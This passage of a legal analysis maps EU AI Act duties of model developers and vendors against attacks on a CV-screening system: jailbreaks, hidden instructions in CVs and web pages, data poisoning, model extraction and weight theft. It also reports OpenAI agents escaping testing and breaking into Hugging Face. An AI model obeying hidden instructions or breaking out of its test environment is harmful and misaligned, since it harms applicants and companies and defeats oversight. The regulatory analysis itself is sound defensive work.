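A developer's main defence would be that the AI Act doesn't apply, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, concluded that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is designed as a product law.

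The Commission rejects this. It told Soares that the systemic-risk duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, including training. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission could enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market. Article 55(1)(b) supports the Commission's reading, since it covers risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if all work before release were exempt.

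The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses this phrase for trials in which a provider deliberately tries out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, so the term is hard to apply to a system that escapes by accident and breaks into a real company.

Much therefore depends on which model the developer was testing. If the model was already on sale in the EU, the exemption wouldn't apply, because it only covers tests done before a model goes on the market. If the developer released the model after the tests, the Commission could argue that the developer's risk assessment had to account for the escape by the time of release. The Commission would have a weaker case if the model was a prototype that the developer never released. The developer might still have broken its commitments under the Code, but the Commission can only fine companies for breaches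 of the Act.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August 2026, so a company could also argue that a fine for events in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have an easier case if it could show that the developer was still in breach in August, for example because it had not corrected its risk assessment or reported an incident.

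Even a successful case might not prevent the next escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut the model down and switched to another. He wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has solved the problem. Cutting off access would be more useful than a market recall for a model that has not been released.

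## Which duty applies when a given attack happens?

Following the CV screener through six attacks shows which company has to prevent each one. A European vendor with 100 employees sells the screener as a web page. It is a high-risk AI system because it ranks job applicants. The screener sends each CV over the internet to a language model that another company, the developer, trained and runs. The model poses systemic risk and went on the EU market in 2026, and its developer has signed the Code of Practice. For the last attack, the developer has also licensed the vendor a copy of the model, which the vendor has fine-tuned (trained further on its own examples) and runs on its own servers.

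Article 15 doesn't apply yet, and the Commission has announced no decision under Article 55. The table is therefore an inference from the legal texts and the Code.

| Attack | Duty | Who bears it | Evidence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder copies the weights from the developer's servers | Article 55(1)(d) | Developer | Security Goal, security measures, Model Report | 2 August 2025 |
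| 2. Rival imitates the model through mass querying | Article 55(1)(d), if the copy would be dangerous | Developer | Monitoring and limits on queries | 2 August 2025 |
| | Article 15(5), if the rival goes through the screener | Vendor | Query limits, results of attempts to copy the product | 2 December 2027 |
| 3. Applicant jailbreaks the screener to get dangerous information | Article 55(1)(a) and (b), perhaps also (d) | Developer | Tests of refusals and filters under attack | 2 August 2025 |
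| | Article 15(5) | Vendor | Risk assessment, restrictions on the chat window | 2 December 2027 |
| 4. Applicant hides instructions in a CV | Article 15(5) | Vendor | Tests with hidden text, warning in the instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
| 5. Somebody poisons the vendor's fine-tuning data | Articles 10 and 15(5) | Vendor | Records of where the data came from, checks on it | 2 December 2027 |
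| 6. Intruder steals the vendor's fine-tuned copy | Article 55(1)(d), arguably | Developer | Security terms in the licence, checks on the vendor | 2 August 2025 |
| | Article 15(1), probably | Vendor | Access controls, encryption | 2 December 2027 |

The developer's duty may start later than a model's release date suggests. The European Commission treats all versions derived from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the company sells them under new names. A release from 2026 could therefore legally count as a model from before August 2025, which would give its developer until 2 August 2027 to comply. Outsiders may be unable to tell, because developers don't always publish which run a release came from. If the screener's model were such a release, no binding AI Act duty would yet apply to any of the six attacks.

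### Imitating the model

A rival can open its own account with the developer, ask the model 100,000 questions about chemistry, and use the answers to build a copy. Only the developer can stop this, but it is debatable whether Article 55(1)(d) requires it to. Recital 115 mentions model theft, but the Code has no measure specifically against extraction. The duty is meant to limit systemic risk, which suggests that the developer should have to guard against a copy that could be dangerous, such as one that gives expert chemistry answers without the developer's filters. That reasoning would not cover a copy that could only rank CVs, because the developer's loss would be purely commercial.

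If the rival uses the screener instead, Article 15(5) treats this as a confidentiality attack, and the vendor has to prevent it. But the vendor and the developer see different parts of the attack. If the rival submits 500 CVs a day from each of 20 accounts, the vendor can see that the accounts resemble one another, while the developer sees only 10,000 extra daily requests from the vendor, which may normally send 200,000.

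The vendor could warn the developer, but Article 25, which governs cooperation between the two companies, doesn't require it to. The article is meant to help the vendor comply, not the developer. A developer that wants such warnings has to require them in its terms of service.

### A jailbreak on the vendor's page

If an applicant gets a recipe for poison gas from the screener's chat window, both companies may have breached a duty. The developer has to make its refusals and filters robust under Commitment 5 of the Code. The vendor has to make the product resilient against outsiders who change its outputs, and an applicant is an outsider. (If a recruiter did the same, the vendor's duty would depend mainly on Article 9, which covers foreseeable misuse.)

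Neither article releases a company because another one is also responsible, though each company might blame the other. The vendor could say that it bought a model that was supposed to refuse such requests, and the developer could say that nobody needs an open chat window to apply for a job. Each company's duty probably depends on what it controls. The developer can train the model to refuse, and the vendor can block questions unrelated to the job before they reach the model. Such a block is easy to add, so a vendor without one would be in a weak position even if the model's refusals were poor.

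### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Suppose the vendor uploads old application files to the developer's fine-tuning service, and somebody has planted false ones that favour graduates of one college. This is the vendor's responsibility, because Article 15(5) names data poisoning and Article 10 sets quality requirements for training data. The vendor may have bought the files from a recruitment agency. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes that data suppliers tell the vendor about their quality checks, the gaps they found and the results of any bias tests.

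It is less clear whether the developer shares the responsibility. A footnote in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that when a customer fine-tunes a model over the internet, control of the weights may be important in deciding who modified the model. Here the developer keeps the weights, so one could argue that the developer made the modification and that its Article 55 duties extend to the new version.

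This makes no difference if the false files make the model prefer one college, because that risk isn't systemic. But if the files contain dangerous questions with helpful answers, they could undo the model's safety training. The developer should then have to act in any case, because Commitment 5 names fine-tuning attacks.

### A stolen copy on the vendor's servers

The vendor's fine-tuned copy is probably the easiest to steal. Fine-tuning on old applications leaves most of a model's abilities in place, so a thief would get nearly everything the developer protects with encryption, background checks and a security team. A vendor with 100 employees is unlikely to have comparable defences.

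Light fine-tuning doesn't make the vendor a model provider, so the vendor has no duty under Article 55. The developer arguably does. The European Commission lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure among the ways of placing it on the market, which makes the developer its provider. Commitment 6 applies until the developer publishes or deletes the weights, so licensing a copy to one customer doesn't end it. The Code also requires a register of every device that holds a copy. A developer that hands over its weights should therefore have to ensure that the customer can protect them.

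The developer could object that the copy is no longer its model because the vendor has changed it. The European Commission partly supports this objection, since it treats a later version as the same model only if the original provider, or someone acting on its behalf, made it. But if the objection held, nobody would be the provider of the fine-tuned copy, and Article 55 would protect a model on the developer's servers but not a nearly identical one on the vendor's. It's hard to believe the legislators wanted this.

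The vendor's own duty under Article 15 mainly concerns harm to applicants, so it is no substitute. An authority would struggle to use it to require protection against a thief who wants help with a bioweapon, because that danger has little to do with recruitment.

### If the assistant writes code

If the vendor instead sells a coding assistant built on the same model, Article 15 no longer applies, because writing code is not on the list of high-risk uses. The vendor then has none of the duties in the table, but the developer's duties stay the same.

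The biggest change concerns hidden instructions, which an attacker could put in the documentation of a free software package. The assistant might then copy a customer's passwords into a public file. The vendor would have no AI Act duty to prevent this, now or after December 2027, and the developer would have that duty only if the danger amounted to a systemic risk. If customers install the assistant on their computers, the vendor comes under the Cyber Resilience Act, but a purely web-based assistant probably falls outside it.

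Whether a system is high-risk depends more on what the vendor intends than on what customers do with it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches a listed use, and it can be high-risk before anyone uses it. But a customer can change that purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system by creating an agent that sifts CVs. An employer that did this with the coding assistant would have to meet Article 15 itself, perhaps without knowing that hidden text is a problem.

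The assistant's vendor must help the employer unless the vendor has ruled out high-risk uses. The 2026 amendments made this duty more concrete. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a page on the Commission's help site for the Act, the vendor must give the employer adequate technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing.

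### If the vendor modifies the model heavily

A vendor becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when this happens, the European Commission uses computation:

threshold = computation used to train the original model ÷ 3

Suppose the developer trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 1.2 × 10^25. The vendor fine-tunes the model on two million old applications of 1,000 tokens each, or two billion tokens. That takes 6 × 400 billion × 2 billion = 4.8 × 10^21 operations, which is 1/2,500 of the threshold.

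The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the vendor would need a third as many tokens as the developer used to reach the threshold. That is five trillion tokens, or five billion applications (about eleven for every person in the EU), far more than an ordinary software vendor will ever use.

If a vendor can't be expected to know how much computation went into the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission uses the legal threshold for systemic risk, 10^25, instead. The vendor's limit is then about 3.3 × 10^24, which in this example is little more than a quarter of the limit it would face if it knew the real figure. For a model without systemic risk, the replacement limit is a third of 10^23.

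The one-third criterion appears to be current. The Commission's FAQ repeated it in 2026, and the 10^25 figure hasn't changed. If the Commission raised that figure, the replacement limit would rise too. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Computation is also a poor measure of danger. The developer of an "uncensored" version can undo much of a model's safety training with a few thousand examples. This takes a tiny fraction of the threshold computation but may greatly change the systemic risk, so the developer could count as a new provider under the general test in the guidelines. The European Commission's FAQ is narrower. It says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed a third of the original computation, which would exclude this developer.

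A vendor that became a provider would have to notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. This would settle the dispute about the sixth attack, because Article 55(1)(d) would require the vendor to protect its own copy.

A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. Suppose an American developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU. If another company integrates the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the European Commission considers that company the model's provider. The company would then have to secure a model that the developer trained and might still control.

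### What the developer must tell the vendor

Under Article 53(1)(b), developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their products, and keep it up to date. The European Commission says the documentation is meant to help these companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. A tendency to obey hidden text is surely such a limitation. The duty has applied since August 2025, doesn't depend on a contract, and covers the coding assistant as well as the CV screener. If the documentation is inadequate, the vendor can complain to the AI Office.

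But a developer might satisfy Article 53 with a general warning that the model can follow instructions in documents. The vendor of the CV screener would learn more from test results, which it can ask for in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires. Article 25(4) is in the chapter on high-risk systems, so it presumably starts to apply when Article 15 does.

The amended paragraph expressly covers suppliers of an "AI model", so the developer can't argue that it supplies only a service. But the paragraph doesn't list what the agreement must contain. A vendor that builds a CV screener from the start therefore has to negotiate for information about failure modes, which an employer that repurposes a coding assistant has an express right to receive. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which would help small vendors that can't bargain with a large developer.

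Schnurr suggests what suppliers could share for Article 15. His list includes:

- how the input performs in different situations, and what could make it worse
- how the supplier tested it
- possible vulnerabilities and existing safeguards
- updates and patches

He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Microsoft, and he pays close attention to the burden on suppliers. In his view, a vendor may ask only for what it needs to meet a specific obligation, unless the input strongly influences the product's risks. The language model does the ranking in the CV screener, so this vendor could ask for a lot.

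Vulnerability reports are sensitive because attackers could use them. Schnurr proposes that suppliers could show the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party instead, though he notes that Article 25(4) doesn't provide a legal basis for either. For prompt injection, it might often be enough for a developer to report how often each type of hidden instruction succeeds, without sharing the exact wording of the most effective ones.

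The vendor may not have a contract with the developer, because many companies get their models through a cloud provider, which may have its own suppliers. Schnurr thinks that Article 25(4) should bind only companies that have a direct contract with the vendor concerning the high-risk system, and that each supplier should collect what it needs from the next one up. This is practical, since a vendor can't sign agreements with companies it doesn't know about. But a question about hidden text might pass through three companies before reaching someone who could answer it. Article 53 is a useful fallback because it requires the developer to give the documentation directly to the companies that build on its model.

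Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but Article 25(4) doesn't contain such an exception. Under that exception, a vendor that built recruitment software despite the developer's ban would still have to meet Article 15 but could expect no help from the developer.

### Answering for a model the vendor can't retrain

The vendor is responsible for defending against hidden instructions in CVs. It can't make the model ignore them, but it controls the rest of the product, so it can filter uploads and restrict what the model can reach. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise recommends limiting what an agent is allowed to do outside the generative model.

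The vendor also doesn't need the developer's help to measure the problem. It can put hidden text in 1,000 test CVs and count how many rise in the ranking. But the result may not stay valid for long. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 applications contain hidden text, the vendor's filter catches 90% of them, and the model obeys one in ten of the rest:

unfair rankings = 50 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.5 per 10,000 applications

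Then the developer releases an updated model that follows instructions more reliably, and it now follows six in ten hidden ones. The number of unfair rankings rises from 0.5 to 3, although the vendor hasn't changed anything.

The vendor therefore needs advance notice of updates more than a detailed account of the model's training. Ideally, it could also keep using the old version until it has tested the new one. Schnurr recommends that suppliers send information about updates without being asked, because the vendor may not know to ask. He also points out that a vendor typically can't see the logs from the supplier's systems. After an attack, those logs might show which version of the model answered and whether a safety filter reacted.

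Neither Article 53 nor Article 25 expressly requires a developer to give notice before updating a model or to keep the old version available. A vendor could argue that both are necessary assistance under Article 25(4), and it would be sensible to include them in the agreement. Without those terms, the vendor has to test the screener continually and might discover a change only after the model has ranked thousands of people.

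An update can also have different legal effects for the two companies. The developer may regard the new version as the same model because it comes from the same pre-training run. For the vendor, the update might be a substantial modification of the screener, which could require a new conformity assessment. The European Commission says that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate such changes in their risk management, but they can only do so if they know about them in advance. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission announced guidelines for 2026 on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain.

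These provisions are probably enough for the vendor to comply with Article 15 if the developer cooperates, but they don't make the model less likely to follow hidden instructions. No AI Act provision requires a developer to reduce that tendency unless it creates a systemic risk, and "assistance" under Article 25(4) is unlikely to include retraining a model for one customer. If the vendor's own measures can't reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, the vendor isn't allowed to sell the screener.

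### When the screener becomes an agent

The Commission has said fairly little about who is responsible for an agent's security. It applies the existing rules to agents and says that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it considers designating the model as posing systemic risk. It has also invited bids for technical help with evaluating the safety and security of agents. It called its views "only preliminary at this stage", and the AI Act Service Desk still had this wording in July 2026.

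Under the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, according to Mondaq. Suppose the vendor splits the screener into one agent that extracts facts from CVs, a second that scores candidates and a third that writes to them. The vendor can't exempt the first agent by claiming that it only converts documents. Hidden text that enters through that agent is an attack on the whole high-risk system, and the vendor has to deal with it.

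Agents also use services that the vendor didn't choose in advance. If the screener searches the web for an applicant's portfolio, the applicant can put hidden instructions on the portfolio page instead of in the CV. Schnurr doubts that the vendor could get a written agreement from every service its agent might contact, especially since a service's operator may not know that a recruitment product is using it. Without such agreements, the vendor would have to treat everything the agent reads on the web as untrusted.

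*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. It advises providers to start by listing every external action the agent can take. For the screener, these might only be reading a CV, searching the web, looking up a record and sending an email. The vendor could then consider how an attacker might use hidden text to misuse each action, and remove the actions the product doesn't need.

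### Gaps and double coverage

The next table shows who has an AI Act duty to prevent each attack at three points. It is again an inference, and it assumes that Article 55 already applies to the model.

| Attack | CV screener in December 2026 | CV screener from 2 December 2027 | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Imitation through the product | Developer, if the copy would be dangerous | Vendor, and developer if the copy would be dangerous | Developer, if the copy would be dangerous |
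| Jailbreak for dangerous information | Developer | Both | Developer |
| Hidden instructions | Nobody, unless the risk is systemic | Vendor | Nobody, unless the risk is systemic |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Nobody, unless it undoes safety training | Vendor | Nobody, unless it undoes safety training |
| Theft of the vendor's copy | Developer, arguably | Developer, arguably, and probably vendor | Developer, arguably |

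For the CV screener, the gaps in the rules on hidden instructions and poisoned data should close in December 2027, except for versions that are already on the market by then and keep the same design. Other laws help only partly. NIS2 and the GDPR may require the vendor to secure its servers and applicants' data, but a candidate who reaches first place by hiding instructions in white text hasn't broken into anything and may not have seen anyone else's data.

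Double coverage takes extra time, because the developer and the vendor both have to work against the same jailbreak and two authorities may ask about it. But the two companies control different defences, and the applicant has to get past both, which makes the overlap less of a problem.

The two duties together give much less protection against theft of the vendor's copy. The developer's duty is aimed at this danger, but the vendor runs the servers, and the vendor's duty mainly concerns applicants. After a theft, the AI Office could ask the developer why it gave a systemic-risk model to a company without a night-time security team. The developer might answer that the copy was no longer its model, and the vendor might say that nobody had told it to prepare for people who want to build weapons. The licence agreement is the obvious place to prevent this, for example by holding the vendor to the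 same Security Goal as the developer. A vendor that can't afford to meet that goal should probably use the model over the internet instead.
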